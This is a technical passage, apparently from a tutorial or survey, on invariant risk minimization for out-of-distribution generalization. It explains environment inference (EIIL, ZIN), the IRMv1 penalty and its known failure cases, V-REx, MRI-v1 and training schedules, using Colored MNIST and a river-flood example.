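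In the example with greenness and brightness, if the averages in the second country were 4 and 2, exactly twice those in the first, any weighted sum of the two features would have twice the average there but the same variance. Its best coefficient would therefore double. The only exceptions are sums that average zero in both countries and so carry no information about the animal. Two environments would be enough to expose both features, because their relations to the label strengthen together.

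Real photographs probably vary in many independent ways. IRM also handles one kind of change poorly even with good environments. In *On the Connection between Invariant Learning and Adversarial Training for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, Xin, Wang and colleagues cite evidence that IRM helps when correlations change but fails under *diversity shift*, where the new data have features absent from training.

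### Searching for environments in unlabelled data

Many datasets have no record of where each example came from. One response is to let an adversary divide the data, looking for the division in which an existing model violates invariance most. Creager, Jacobsen and Zemel (2020), in *Environment Inference for Invariant Learning*, proposed a method of this kind, known as EIIL. It has three steps:

1. Train a reference model, usually by ERM, in the hope that it relies on the spurious features.
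2. Keep that model fixed and give every training example a probability of belonging to each of two environments. Adjust these probabilities to maximise the gradient penalty that IRM would normally minimise.
3. Keep the resulting environments fixed and train a new model on them from scratch, using IRM or another method that needs environments.

If the reference model uses only a spurious feature with two values, one way to violate invariance as much as possible is to put the examples where this feature agrees with the label in one environment and the rest in the other. For Colored MNIST, colour then agrees with the label 100% of the time in one environment and 0% in the other, compared with 90% and 80% in the original environments. Shape still predicts the label 75% of the time in both, so a model can satisfy the invariance constraint by using shape.

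But the search criterion does not distinguish this useful division from a useless one that also has the maximum violation. Creager and colleagues show that putting all the positive examples in one environment and all the negative ones in the other also reaches the maximum. Knowing the environment would then reveal the label, and no useful feature could be invariant.

Their experiments nevertheless gave large improvements over ERM. The last column shows a method that received the original environments or groups:

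| Data | Measure | ERM | EIIL | Given labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colored MNIST | Test accuracy | 13.8% | 68.4% | 65.5% |
| Waterbirds | Worst-group accuracy | 60.3% | 78.7% | 84.6% |
| CivilComments | Worst-group accuracy | 61.6% | 67.0% | 69.8% |
| Adult-Confounded | Test accuracy | 31.1% | 78.8% | – |

On Colored MNIST, EIIL did slightly better than IRM with the original environments, but the difference was about as large as the variation between runs. *Continual Invariant Risk Minimization* (2023) also found that inferred environments could be better than the original ones, and that they made invariant training possible with data from a single environment.

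Waterbirds consists of pictures of birds pasted onto land or water backgrounds. Most waterbirds in the training set appear on water, and only 56 training pictures show one on land. EIIL raised accuracy on the worst combination of bird and background by 18 points, while average accuracy fell only from 97.3% to 96.9%. The third step used GroupDRO, a method that minimises the risk of the worst group, so this gain does not show that IRM itself works on such pictures. The search worked better with a reference model that was not fully trained, perhaps because networks learn easy features such as background colour first.

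In CivilComments, the task is to detect toxic online comments, and the groups are comments that mention particular identities. On this dataset, Creager and colleagues used a simpler search that in effect separated the reference model's errors from its correct answers. They chose the training settings by worst-group accuracy on validation data, so the procedure as a whole still required group labels. Adult-Confounded is a set of census records in which race and sex help to predict income in the training data, but their correlation with income is reversed in the test data.

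EIIL depends heavily on the reference model having learned the wrong feature. Creager and colleagues tested this by changing how many labels they flipped in Colored MNIST. When they flipped more than 20%, EIIL did at least as well as IRM. Between 10% and 20%, it was worse than IRM but better than ERM. Below 10%, shape predicted the label better than colour, so ERM learned shape and generalised well. EIIL then looked for a division in which shape was unreliable, and failed. EIIL did well at every noise level when they gave it a reference model built to use only colour.

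Creager and colleagues also tried alternating between updating the model and updating the environments, but saw no benefit. *Environment Diversification with Multi-head Neural Network for Invariant Learning* (2023) also alternates, between a network that infers environments and one that learns from them, so that what the second learns about invariant features can improve the next division of the data.

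Ye, Tang and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Invariant Learning*, turned the search for environments into a minimax problem. An adversary divides the data in the way that is hardest for the current model, the model trains on that division with a method such as IRM, and the two steps repeat. The division is differentiable, so gradient methods can optimise it. EIIL, by contrast, chooses the division only once, against a fixed reference model. Ye and colleagues reported better and more stable results than earlier methods on several datasets, including Colored MNIST and a set of film-review sentences with punctuation as the spurious feature. They also found that the method tolerated a strong data-poisoning attack, in which someone deliberately corrupts the training data.

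### When the search needs side information

No search of this kind can work in general if it has only inputs and labels. Lin, Tan and colleagues (2022), in *ZIN*, proved this and gave a simple example with two features. In the pooled data, one feature agrees with the label 75% of the time and the other 85%. At least two explanations fit these data:

- The 75% feature is invariant. The other agrees with the label 80% of the time in one environment and 90% in another.
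- The 85% feature is invariant. The other agrees with the label 80% of the time in one environment and 70% in another.

If the environments are equally large, both explanations give the same pooled distribution, so no algorithm can tell from it which feature to keep, even with unlimited data. Their theorem extends this to any pooled distribution, because another process with different invariant features could always generate the same data.

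The first explanation describes Colored MNIST, with shape as the 75% feature and colour as the 85% feature. Lin and colleagues built a second dataset, MCOLOR, from the other explanation, so that colour was invariant and shape was spurious. The test accuracies were:

| Method | Environment labels | Colored MNIST | MCOLOR |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | No | 14.5% | 80.1% |
| EIIL | No | 67.2% | 17.8% |
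| IRM | Yes | 66.4% | 84.7% |

EIIL's success on Colored MNIST therefore depended on the assumption that the feature ERM prefers is the spurious one. This may often be reasonable, but researchers cannot confirm it from the training data. *Provably Invariant Learning without Domain Information* aims for guarantees without environment labels or side information, but any such guarantee must also rest on assumptions about how the data were generated.

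The solution in *ZIN* is to use side information Z, such as the time or place at which someone took a photograph. An adversary may divide the data only according to Z. It looks for the division that maximises the gap between the loss of the shared classifier and the losses of separate classifiers trained for each environment, while the model tries to minimise that gap along with its ordinary loss. Lin and colleagues proved that, under some further assumptions, the method finds the invariant features if two conditions hold:

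- Once the invariant features are known, no division based on Z provides any more information about the label.
- For every spurious feature, some division based on Z changes its relation to the label.

They also proved that both conditions are necessary. If the first fails, the method discards invariant features, and if the second fails, it keeps spurious ones. An adversary that can assign each example to an environment separately, as in EIIL, can violate the first condition by sorting examples by label. For the same reason, Z must not be a direct cause or a direct effect of the label.

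Good side information helped in their experiments. In one task, models trained on houses built between 1900 and 1950 had to predict the prices of houses built later. With the year of construction as Z, the mean squared error in the worst test period was 0.48, compared with 0.67 for ERM and 0.68 for IRM with environments of ten years each. EIIL's error was 1.39, and giving it the year as an extra input didn't help.

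Another task was to tell whether people in photographs were smiling, where gender was a misleading clue. ERM's worst test accuracy was 47.6%. Using one annotation as Z, such as whether the person looked young, made no difference, but using seven raised the worst accuracy to 67.3%. IRM reached 75.0% when the environments were based on gender itself.

In a third task, the model identified land cover from satellite data and was tested on Africa after training on other continents. It reached 66.1% accuracy with location as side information and 62.5% with climate. Lin and colleagues attribute the lower accuracy to the fact that climate is informative about land cover, which violates their first condition. EIIL reached 64.8% without any side information, so its assumption about the reference model seems to have held on this task.

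### Generating new environments

Dividing existing data cannot produce a situation that the data do not contain. Some researchers therefore train a model to create harder examples. To do this, they need to know what the model can change in an example without changing its correct label.

*diffIRM* (Mo, Xiang and Di, 2025) applies this idea to forecasts over networks, such as traffic at many points on a road system. A neural network produces a mask that marks which parts of the input seem causal. A diffusion model, which generates data by gradually removing noise, then replaces the unmarked parts. The diffusion model is trained to maximise the prediction error, and the mask network is trained to minimise it. Each sample from the diffusion model serves as a new environment, and the training loss penalises the predictor if a separate predictor for that environment would do better.

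They tested the method on the river example with σ² equal to 4 and 7. ERM gave rainfall a coefficient of 0.11 and the gauge 0.89, and adding random disturbances to the data changed these to 0.34 and 0.53. (With equal amounts of data from the two regions, ERM's coefficients should be about 0.15 and 0.85.) diffIRM gave 0.93 and 0.10, close to the ideal of 1 and 0. But the 0.10 weight on the gauge still matters in the worst case, because a broken gauge that reads a million would shift the prediction by 100,000.

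Mo and colleagues also report that diffIRM forecast better than the methods they compared it with on three mobility datasets. They prove that diffIRM identifies the causal features if and only if the mask network identifies them once the two networks reach equilibrium. This guarantee is rather weak, because finding the right mask is most of the original problem.

Zhang, DeMilt and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Label Invariant Graph Data Augmentations for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, aim to stop IRM from settling on the ERM solution when the training environments are few or too similar. They classify graphs, which consist of nodes joined by links, and they do not need to learn what is causal because they chose data where they already know. In several of their datasets, the label depends only on the pattern of links, so hiding some of the node information cannot change it. Their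 method, RIA, trains one network to hide node information in the way that most increases the classifier's loss. After several such steps, the classifier takes one step to reduce both its loss and an invariance penalty on the altered graphs.

Adding RIA to IRM had mixed results. On a graph version of Colored MNIST, it raised accuracy in new environments from 26.9% to 41.6%, compared with 28.3% for ERM. On film-review sentences represented as graphs, it raised accuracy from 79.0% to 81.7%, but ERM reached 81.2%. On Motif, an artificial dataset in which the classifier must recognise a small pattern within a larger graph, it lowered accuracy from 69.8% to 33.9% when the larger graph was of an unfamiliar type.

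Zhang and colleagues attribute the failure on Motif to its very simple node information. Motif accuracy also fell on data like the training data, from 91.8% to 33.7%, so the altered graphs seem to have prevented the classifier from learning the task at all. They advise using varied alterations that change the training distribution only slightly, because sudden changes can overcorrect the model.

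## Turning the aim into a penalty that can be trained

Even with suitable environments, solving the constrained IRM problem directly would mean refitting the best classifier in every environment after each small change to Φ. Arjovsky and colleagues therefore replaced the constraints with a penalty:

minimise Σ [ R^e(w∘Φ) + λ × D(w, Φ, e) ] over Φ and w, summing over all e in E_tr

D measures how far w is from the best classifier for Φ in environment e, and the weight λ sets how heavily that gap is penalised. With λ = 0 the problem is ERM. Gradient descent needs a D that changes smoothly with Φ and w, which rules out the most obvious choice.

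### From distances to gradients

That choice is the squared distance between w and the best classifier w_e. For a linear classifier and the squared loss, least squares gives

w_e = E[ΦΦᵀ]⁻¹ E[ΦY]

where Φ is short for Φ(X^e) and Y for Y^e. In the river example, suppose that Φ returns the rainfall X₁ and c times the gauge reading X₂, and that w is (1, 0), so it ignores the gauge. The representation is invariant only at c = 0. For any other c, the best classifier uses the gauge and divides its coefficient by c to undo the scaling. In the region with σ² = 10, the squared distance is

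(10/11)² × (1 + 1/c²)

The penalty is 1.7 at c = 1, 83 at c = 0.1 and about 8,300 at c = 0.01. At exactly c = 0 it drops to zero, because the classifier can no longer use the gauge. Gradient descent would never find that point, since everywhere else the penalty falls as c moves away from zero. For very large c, the penalty levels off at 0.83 in this example, although Arjovsky and colleagues write that it approaches zero. They also tried strongly regularising the least-squares fit, which did not help.

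The matrix inverse causes the problem, because it divides by c. Multiplying both sides by the matrix removes the division and gives the *normal equations* of least squares, E[ΦΦᵀ]w = E[ΦY], which hold exactly when w is optimal. The new penalty measures how badly w violates them:

D_lin = ‖ E[ΦΦᵀ]w − E[ΦY] ‖²

In the same example D_lin is 100c², a smooth curve with its minimum at the invariant representation.

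Training could still shrink the penalty without making the predictor any more invariant. Dividing Φ by 100 and multiplying w by 100 leaves every prediction unchanged but reduces D_lin by a factor of 10,000. Arjovsky and colleagues prevented this by fixing w. In principle, this does not restrict the possible predictors, because the opposite change to the representation can undo any invertible change to the classifier. Instead of looking for a pair (Φ, w), one can choose a non-zero w in advance and look for a Φ on which that w is optimal in every environment.

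Even w = (1, 0, …, 0) would do, although it uses only the first output of Φ. Arjovsky and colleagues explain this with a theorem about linear predictors. Let v be the list of a predictor's coefficients, and suppose the risks are convex and differentiable. Then v is a representation followed by a linear classifier that is optimal in every environment if and only if

v · ∇R^e(v) = 0 for every e

The left side is the rate at which the risk changes when all the coefficients grow in proportion. If the classifier is optimal, rescaling it cannot lower the risk, so this rate must be zero. Conversely, if the rate is zero in every environment, v is perpendicular to all the gradients. Some Φ then discards the directions of the gradients and keeps v, and no linear classifier on top of it can improve on v. A representation with a single output, multiplied by w = 1, is therefore enough.

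For the squared loss, each of these conditions describes an ellipsoid in the space of coefficients, and the solutions are the points that lie on every environment's ellipsoid. In the river example, two ellipses meet at the rainfall-only rule and at the rule that always predicts zero. The problem is therefore not convex, and the result of training can depend on the starting coefficients.

With a single output, D_lin is the squared derivative of the risk with respect to w, apart from a constant factor. This derivative exists for other losses too, which gives the final version, IRMv1:

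minimise Σ [ R^e(Φ) + λ × ( d/dw R^e(w × Φ) at w = 1 )² ] over Φ

Φ now makes the whole prediction, and w is a dummy multiplier that stays at 1. If the network has several outputs, the same w multiplies all of them.

In binary classification, Φ returns a *logit*, a number that the logistic function turns into a probability. Multiplying all the logits by a number above 1 makes every prediction more confident, and multiplying them by a positive number below 1 makes every prediction less confident. The penalty is therefore zero if no such rescaling would lower the loss in any environment.

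### Estimating the penalty from batches

The penalty squares a derivative, which neural network training estimates from small random batches. Squaring a noisy estimate gives a value that is too large on average, because it adds the variance of the noise. Arjovsky and colleagues avoid this by computing the derivative on two separate batches from the same environment and multiplying the results. The errors in the two batches are independent, so the product is correct on average, although it can be negative on any one step.

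```
repeat:
    total = 0
    for each training environment e:
        draw separate batches A and B from e
        w = 1.0
        loss_A = average loss of w × Φ(x) on A
        loss_B = average loss of w × Φ(x) on B
        g_A = derivative of loss_A with respect to w
        g_B = derivative of loss_B with respect to w
        total = total + (loss_A + loss_B)/2 + λ × g_A × g_B
    change the parameters of Φ to reduce total
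```

The last line never changes w, but it requires software that can differentiate g_A and g_B again, with respect to the parameters of Φ. Arjovsky and colleagues' code gets the two batches by splitting one batch into its even-numbered and odd-numbered examples. *Do You CARE to Generalize?* (2026), which looks for robust directions for concepts inside language models, still uses this method for its IRM baseline.

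### Colored MNIST

The best-known test of IRMv1 is Colored MNIST, where shape agrees with the label 75% of the time in every environment, and colour 80% and 90% of the time in training but only 10% in the test. The accuracies, averaged over ten runs, were:

| Method | Training environments | Test environment |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 87.4% | 17.1% |
| IRMv1 | 70.8% | 66.9% |
| ERM on grey digits | 73.5% | 73.0% |
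| Best possible with shape alone | 75% | 75% |

ERM relied on colour. Its training accuracy is higher than the 85% that colour alone allows on average, so it must also have memorised some of the randomly flipped labels. IRMv1's training accuracy was about 17 points lower than ERM's, but its test accuracy was 50 points higher.

However, the comparison gives IRMv1 an advantage. Kamath, Tangella and colleagues (2021) point out in *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* that Arjovsky and colleagues tried random settings for IRMv1 and kept the network with the best worst-case accuracy over all three environments, including the test environment. They did not tune ERM this way. The result therefore shows that IRMv1 can find a predictor based mainly on shape, but not that anyone would have chosen it without the test data.

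IRMv1 was not perfectly invariant. Arjovsky and colleagues plotted how often the label was 1 at each value of the logit in each environment. IRMv1's curves were closer together than ERM's but separated at extreme logits, where there were few examples. They also acknowledge that matching the features within each label across environments could in principle have worked equally well here, because the mix of digits and the proportions of the labels are the same in every environment.

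### How large the penalty weight has to be

Colored MNIST is simple enough to calculate how strong the penalty must be. Take a predictor that sees only colour and is fitted by ERM to equal amounts of data from the two training environments. It assigns probability 0.85 to the label that the colour suggests, which corresponds to a logit of log(0.85/0.15) = 1.73. If colour agrees with the label in a fraction p of an environment's examples, the derivative in the penalty is

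1.73 × (0.85 − p)

This is 0.087 in the environment with p = 0.8, where the predictor is too confident, and −0.087 in the one with p = 0.9, where it is not confident enough. The squares add up to about 0.015. The best shape-only predictor has zero penalty but a higher total cross-entropy, 1.125 compared with 0.845. Its IRMv1 objective is therefore lower only if λ is greater than 0.279/0.015, or about 19.

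This calculation compares only two candidates, and others are harder to rule out. The best ERM predictor using both shape and colour has a total risk of 0.709 and squared gradients that sum to 0.0067, so shape alone beats it only when λ exceeds about 62. No finite λ removes colour completely, because giving colour a small weight in the shape-only predictor lowers the risk in proportion to that weight, while the penalty grows only with its square. At λ = 10,000, the best predictor still gives colour a logit of roughly 0.02.

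Wang, He and Cui (2026), in *From Objectives to What Models Learn*, explain such leftovers with the physics of phase transitions. They study a simple model in which a feature's coefficient is the product of two trained parameters. In this model, a penalty whose leading term is second order in the parameters can remove a spurious feature entirely at some finite strength, while one whose leading term is fourth order shrinks the feature but always leaves some of it. IRMv1's penalty is fourth order because it grows with the square of the coefficient, which is itself a product of two parameters. Wang and colleagues confirmed the predicted difference in small controlled experiments, including one based on MNIST.

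One cannot make λ arbitrarily large, because finite samples are never exactly invariant. Kamath and colleagues showed this with three environments in which shape was wrong exactly 25% of the time. To imitate sampling noise, they changed these error rates to 24.5%, 25.5% and 25.1%, and made similar changes for colour. When they enforced the constraint exactly on the altered environments, the only solution was to predict zero for everything. When they used the penalty instead, the altered and unaltered environments gave similar results at small λ, but as λ grew, the solution for the altered ones abruptly collapsed to zero.

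Noise is also why the two batches matter. Squaring the derivative from a single batch of 100 examples per environment would make the shape-only predictor appear to have a penalty of about 0.0045 on average, almost a third of the colour-only predictor's true penalty.

### A zero penalty does not prove invariance

Arjovsky and colleagues left open whether a predictor that is not invariant could survive both the penalty and the risk term. Kamath and colleagues found one in a version of Colored MNIST reduced to two bits. The label Y is 1 or −1 with equal probability, and the inputs are noisy copies of it:

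X₁ = Y, with its sign flipped with probability α

X₂ = Y, with its sign flipped with probability β_e

X₁ stands for shape and X₂ for colour. Shape's error rate, α, is the same in every environment, while colour's, β_e, varies. In the counterexample, α is 0.1 and the training environments have β_e = 0.2 and 0.25. Shape therefore predicts the label better than colour even during training, which should make the problem easier than the original.

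Consider a linear predictor v₁X₁ + v₂X₂ with the squared loss. Write a for 1 − 2α, which is 0.8 here, and b_e for 1 − 2β_e. The penalty is zero in environment e if

v₁² + v₂² + 2ab_e v₁v₂ = av₁ + b_e v₂

Subtracting the equation for one environment from the equation for the other leaves v₂(2av₁ − 1) = 0. If v₂ is zero, v₁ is either 0, which gives the always-zero predictor, or 0.8, which gives the correct shape-only predictor. But v₁ can also be 1/(2a) = 0.625, and then v₂ is 0.331 or −0.331. These two solutions use colour, and neither depends on β_e, so their penalty is zero however reliable colour is. Adding more environments of this kind would not rule them out.

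The solution with the positive colour coefficient has a lower training loss than the shape-only predictor, so IRMv1 approaches it as λ grows. The table gives half the mean squared error, the loss that Kamath and colleagues used:

| Method | Weight on shape | Weight on colour | Loss at β = 0.2 | Loss at β = 0.25 | Loss at β = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 0.69 | 0.25 | 0.15 | 0.16 | 0.28 |
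| Exact IRM | 0.80 | 0 | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| IRMv1, very large λ | 0.63 | 0.33 | 0.15 | 0.17 | 0.38 |

Here a stronger penalty makes the predictor rely *more* on colour, and IRMv1 does worse than ERM when the colours are reversed. All three predictors still classify every example by its shape, so they have the same accuracy and differ only in confidence. Measuring accuracy alone would therefore miss the failure.

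The predictor passes the test because its errors cancel out. In the environment with β = 0.2, when shape and colour both point to the label 1, the average label is 0.946 and the predictor returns 0.956, slightly too high. When shape points to 1 and colour to −1, the average is 0.385 and the predictor returns 0.294, too low. Multiplying all the outputs by one number cannot correct both errors. A non-linear classifier could correct each separately, and it would need different corrections in the other environment, where the second average is 0.5 instead of 0.385. The exact IRM constraint allows non-linear classifiers and therefore rejects this predictor, whereas IRMv1 accepts it because it tests only linear ones.

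Léon Bottou, who co-wrote the original IRM paper, showed that the extra solutions exist for the squared loss only if α is below about 0.146 or above 0.854. For the logistic loss, Kamath and colleagues found the same failure when α was below about 0.077. The original Colored MNIST has α = 0.25, which is outside both ranges, so the problem could not have appeared in the 2019 experiment.

Kamath and colleagues also trained neural networks on coloured digits, with 100 random choices of settings and training data. On the original problem, IRMv1 had a clearly lower test loss than ERM. On the counterexample, the two performed about equally badly, although the theory predicts that IRMv1 does worse for exact solutions. IRMv1's disadvantage was clearest when the network processed colour and shape separately and colour was the invariant feature.

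### When exact IRM chooses the wrong predictor

Kamath and colleagues gave a second example in which even exact IRM picks the wrong predictor, after correctly identifying all the invariant ones. The example has two inputs, X₁ and X₂, each equal to −1, 0 or 1. In every environment, the average label is 0.3X₁ given X₁ alone and 0.3X₂ given X₂ alone. The inputs' joint relation to the label changes between environments, so an invariant predictor can use either input but not both.

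The environments also differ in how often X₂ is zero, and therefore uninformative. One could think of X₂ as an animal's horns, which are equally good evidence wherever they are visible but are hidden in more of the pictures from some countries. The probability that X₂ is zero is 1/3 + 2θ, where θ varies between −1/6 and 1/3. The losses are

using X₁: 0.47

using X₂: 0.47 + 0.09θ

If θ is negative in all the training environments, IRM selects X₂ because it has the lower training loss. As θ approaches 1/3, X₂ is almost always zero and the loss rises to 0.5, the same as for always predicting zero. With X₁, the loss would have stayed at 0.47. The difference is small, but it cannot be due to the penalty, the optimisation or the number of environments.

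Kamath and colleagues note that requiring the *joint* distribution of the label and the representation to stay the same would rule out X₂. This requirement is usually too strict, because no predictor can meet it if label proportions differ between environments.

They also asked when predictors that are invariant across the training environments stay invariant across a larger family of environments. If there are finitely many possible inputs and labels, and the probabilities are analytic functions of the parameters that distinguish the environments, almost any two training environments are enough for exact IRM. Analytic functions are so smooth that their behaviour in a small region determines their behaviour everywhere else. Continuity alone is not enough, because shape could be perfectly stable in all the training environments and become unreliable beyond them. For the linear version, their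 general proof needs a continuous range of training environments, although two are enough in the two-bit example.

### Equalising the risks

Other penalties compare something else across environments. Krueger, Caballero and colleagues (2020), in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation*, compare the risks themselves. Their method, V-REx, penalises the variance of the training risks:

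minimise Σ R^e(f) + β × Var(R^1(f), …, R^m(f))

Here m is the number of training environments and β is the penalty weight (not the error rate in the two-bit example).

The idea is that trends between the training environments may continue beyond them. On Colored MNIST, the colour-only predictor has a risk of 0.51 where colour is 80% reliable and 0.34 where it is 90% reliable. Extrapolating linearly to 70% reliability gives a risk of 2 × 0.51 − 0.34 = 0.68. The shape-only predictor has a risk of 0.56 in all three environments. Worst-case training on the two observed environments would select the colour-only predictor, because its highest risk there is 0.51, but including the extrapolated environment reverses the choice. Krueger and colleagues also developed a minimax version, MM-REx, that uses such extrapolated combinations directly, but found the variance penalty simpler, more stable and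 more effective.

With the settings Arjovsky and colleagues used, V-REx reached 68.7% in the Colored MNIST test and MM-REx 66.1%, close to IRMv1's 66.9%. Krueger and colleagues acknowledge that those settings had been tuned on the test environment. On four standard benchmarks where they selected models without test data, V-REx, IRMv1 and ERM performed about equally well.

V-REx had a clearer advantage over IRMv1 when the mix of inputs also changed. Krueger and colleagues made three such variants of Colored MNIST by varying the balance of the classes, of particular digits or of shades of red and green, and V-REx did better on each. They also tried 340 random settings at each level of imbalance. At a strong imbalance, IRMv1 never beat random guessing, while V-REx did so in only 4.4%, 23.7% and 2.0% of the trials on the three variants.

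Krueger and colleagues proved that equalising risk across environments yields the causal predictor if the inputs include all the causes of the label, the environments come from interventions on the inputs, and the label is equally hard to predict at every value of the inputs. In the linear case, three different interventions on each input are enough. But if the label is noisier in one environment than in another, the causal predictor has unequal risks and V-REx penalises it.

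The river example shows how badly this can go wrong. Predicting from rainfall alone has errors of 10 and 20. For a predictor aX₁ + bX₂, the risk is

σ² [ (1 − a − b)² + (1 − b)² ] + b²

This is the same in both regions only if the bracket is zero, which requires a = 0 and b = 1. The only linear predictor with equal risks is therefore the gauge reading, the spurious feature that IRM was meant to discard. Krueger and colleagues likewise found that when the noise differed between environments in Arjovsky and colleagues' synthetic regressions, V-REx performed poorly and IRM succeeded.

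In *Risk Variance Penalization*, Xie, Ye and colleagues (2020) objected that V-REx lacked theoretical support. They proposed a slightly different penalty on the variation of the risks, with a theoretical analysis and a method for choosing its weight.

### Reversing the condition

IRM requires the average label to be the same for a given output. Huh and Baidya (2022), in *The Missing Invariance Principle Found*, reverse this and require the average *output* to be the same for a given *label*. They call the condition MRI, and its practical version, MRI-v1, compares one number across environments, the average product of the output and the label:

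E[ f(X^e) × Y^e ] = E[ f(X^e′) × Y^e′ ]

The argument for MRI-v1 is that IRMv1 fails because it never compares environments directly. For the squared loss, IRMv1's penalty is zero if the average of f × Y equals the average of f² within each environment. Both averages can change between environments as long as they stay equal to each other. In Kamath and colleagues' counterexample, the predictor that uses colour has both averages at 0.70 in one training environment and 0.67 in the other. IRMv1's penalty is therefore zero, but MRI-v1 penalises the difference between 0.70 and 0.67.

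For a linear predictor, the MRI-v1 condition is also a linear equation in the coefficients, so the squared-loss problem is convex and has none of the misleading extra solutions. Huh and Baidya proved that MRI-v1 removes all spurious features if the environments outnumber those features and differ sufficiently. Their result does not require Gaussian noise, unlike Rosenfeld and colleagues' similar result for IRM.

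The price is a stronger assumption, that neither the distribution of the labels nor that of the invariant features changes between environments. The river example violates it, because both rainfall and river level vary more in the second region. There the average product is σ²(a + 2b), which is the same in both regions only if a = −2b. Among the predictors that satisfy this, the one with the lowest risk always predicts zero. If each penalty is enforced strictly and the predictor is linear, the two examples give these solutions:

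| Penalty | What it requires | Two-bit counterexample | River example |
|---|---|---|---|
| IRMv1 | Rescaling the output would not help in any environment | Shape and colour | Rainfall |
| V-REx | Equal risks | Shape | Gauge |
| MRI-v1 | Equal averages of output × label | Shape | Always zero |

None of the penalties is best in general, and choosing between them requires some knowledge of what changes between environments.

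In Huh and Baidya's experiments, MRI-v1 usually did better than IRMv1, by a margin that depended on the optimisation method and the measure. With the more stable of their two ways of enforcing the constraints, MRI-v1 and IRMv1 were almost tied on the original Colored MNIST, at 65% and 66%. They also made a second version in which shape agreed with the label 90% of the time, while colour agreed with it 100% of the time in one training environment and 80% in the other. Test accuracy was again similar, at 90% and 91%, but IRMv1's cross-entropy rose from 0.17 in training to 0.47 in the test, while MRI-v1's rose only from 0.25 to 0.29. As in the two-bit counterexample, most of IRMv1's remaining dependence on colour did not show up in its accuracy.

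Neither method significantly outperformed ERM on two collections of real photographs, including the camera-trap pictures from "Recognition in Terra Incognita". Huh and Baidya attribute this to a lack of overlap between the environments. Both methods need that overlap for their conditions to provide much information about new data.

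## Getting the penalised training to converge

Even with a suitable penalty, training may not reach the predictor that minimises the objective. An IRMv1 run can stall at a useless predictor, return to the ERM solution, or reduce the penalty to zero while still relying on spurious features. These failures look different in a training log and need different remedies.

### Starting too close to zero

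With the squared loss, IRMv1's solutions lie where the environments' ellipsoids intersect. Arjovsky and colleagues point out that the intersection can consist of separate pieces, one of which contains the predictor that always returns zero. Training has to cross a region of higher penalty to get from one piece to another.

The river example shows this most simply if we ignore the gauge and predict a × X₁. The penalty, summed over the two regions, is

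2000 × a² × (1 − a)²

The penalty is zero at a = 1, the correct rule, but also at a = 0, and it rises to 125 halfway between them. If the penalty weight is large, gradient descent that starts well below a = 0.5 moves towards 0.

The trap remains after the gauge is added. With λ = 10,000 and small steps, training that starts from coefficients of 0.1 for rainfall and 0 for the gauge ends near 0.15 and −0.07. The total risk there is 59.6, compared with 60 for always predicting zero and 30 for the correct rule.

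Neural networks are especially prone to this problem, because a newly initialised network usually returns logits close to zero. Suppose a network on Colored MNIST could use only shape. Its best logit would be about 1.10, a probability of 75%. With a penalty weight of a million, the objective has a second local minimum at a logit of about 0.000002. The objective rises by about 8,000 between the two minima, although the total risk is only 0.26 lower at 1.10 than at the second minimum.

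In such a run, the loss in each environment stays near 0.69, the cross-entropy of guessing between two labels. Accuracy stays near 50%, yet the penalty is almost zero, so a small penalty alone does not show that training has succeeded.

### Ordinary training first, then the penalty

The usual remedy is to start with ordinary training and add the penalty later. In the river example, ERM gives coefficients of about 0.06 for rainfall and 0.94 for the gauge. If the penalty is then switched on with λ = 10,000, small gradient steps follow a narrow valley to about 0.98 for rainfall and 0.12 for the gauge. The remaining weight on the gauge is hard to remove because the two ellipses touch at the correct solution without crossing, so the penalty is very flat along the valley. Even with λ at a million, the gauge's weight is still about 0.03.

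This is one reason penalty weights are often so large. Zhang, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *What Is Missing in IRM Training and Evaluation?*, give the original schedule for Colored MNIST as 500 epochs (passes through the training data). The first 190 are mostly a warm-up, and the penalty weight is a million.

The objective changes abruptly. With a weight of a million, the best ERM predictor's penalty of 0.0067 adds 6,700 to the loss. The log should therefore show a huge jump in the total loss, followed by a fall in training accuracy. This fall is expected, because a predictor that stops using colour loses some accuracy on the training data.

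Arjovsky and colleagues' sample code for the linear problem has no warm-up. It starts with every coefficient at 1, well away from zero, and from the first step it weights the penalty 100,000 times as heavily as the error. It sets this ratio by shrinking the error term instead of multiplying the penalty, which keeps the gradients from becoming enormous without moving the minimum.

It is hard to know how long the warm-up should last. In *Rich Feature Construction for the Optimization-Generalization Dilemma*, Zhang, Lopez-Paz and Bottou (2022) gave networks between 0 and 250 epochs of ordinary training on Colored MNIST before applying nine different methods, including IRMv1 and V-REx. They tried five penalty weights for each method and used the test data to decide when to stop. All nine methods failed at every penalty weight without a warm-up. The effect of warm-up length was inconsistent, and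 too long a warm-up could lower accuracy by more than 20 points.

IRMv1 reached 54.0% from a random start and 68.9% after ordinary training, compared with 72.1% for a network trained on shape alone. The first figure is close to what a nearly constant predictor would score, so the trap at zero may explain it. The comparison also makes the methods look better than they would in a real application, where nobody can choose the stopping point on test data.

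Ordinary training may help partly because it gives the network features to choose from. Zhang, Lopez-Paz and Bottou therefore proposed building a wider range of features before applying any penalty. Their method, called Bonsai, works as follows:

1. Train a network normally and separate the examples it classifies correctly from those it gets wrong.
2. Train a new network to minimise the loss on the worse of the two groups, which forces it to find other features.
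3. Repeat this, adding the groups formed by each new network.
4. Train one final network whose representation can reproduce the predictions of all the earlier ones.

Starting from these features, IRMv1 reached 66.5% or 69.9%, depending on the version, and V-REx reached 70.3% or 69.9%, compared with 69.3% after ordinary training. These are small gains over a well-chosen warm-up. The method's main advantage is that it depends less on guessing the right warm-up length. It also worked on a reversed version of Colored MNIST in which shape is the better predictor during training, where methods that always look for the second-easiest feature fail.

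### Letting the weights change during training

The warm-up does not resolve the basic conflict between the risk and the penalty. On Colored MNIST, ignoring colour raises the training risk, so no training run can minimise both. Near the ERM solution, their gradients often point in opposing directions.

A fixed weight λ on the penalty may miss a good compromise. Suppose three predictors have risks of 0, 0.6 and 1 and penalties of 1, 0.6 and 0. None of them is better than another on both measures, but the middle one never has the lowest total, whatever the value of λ. Its total, 0.6 + 0.6λ, is always higher than the smaller of the other two totals, λ and 1.

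A solution is *Pareto optimal* if no other solution is at least as good on every objective and better on at least one. *Pareto Invariant Risk Minimization* (Chen, Zhou and colleagues, 2022) used this idea to show that changing the weights on the risk and the penalty cannot fix IRMv1's failure on Kamath and colleagues' two-bit counterexample. The misleading predictor in that example has zero penalty and a lower risk than the correct one, so the correct one isn't Pareto optimal.

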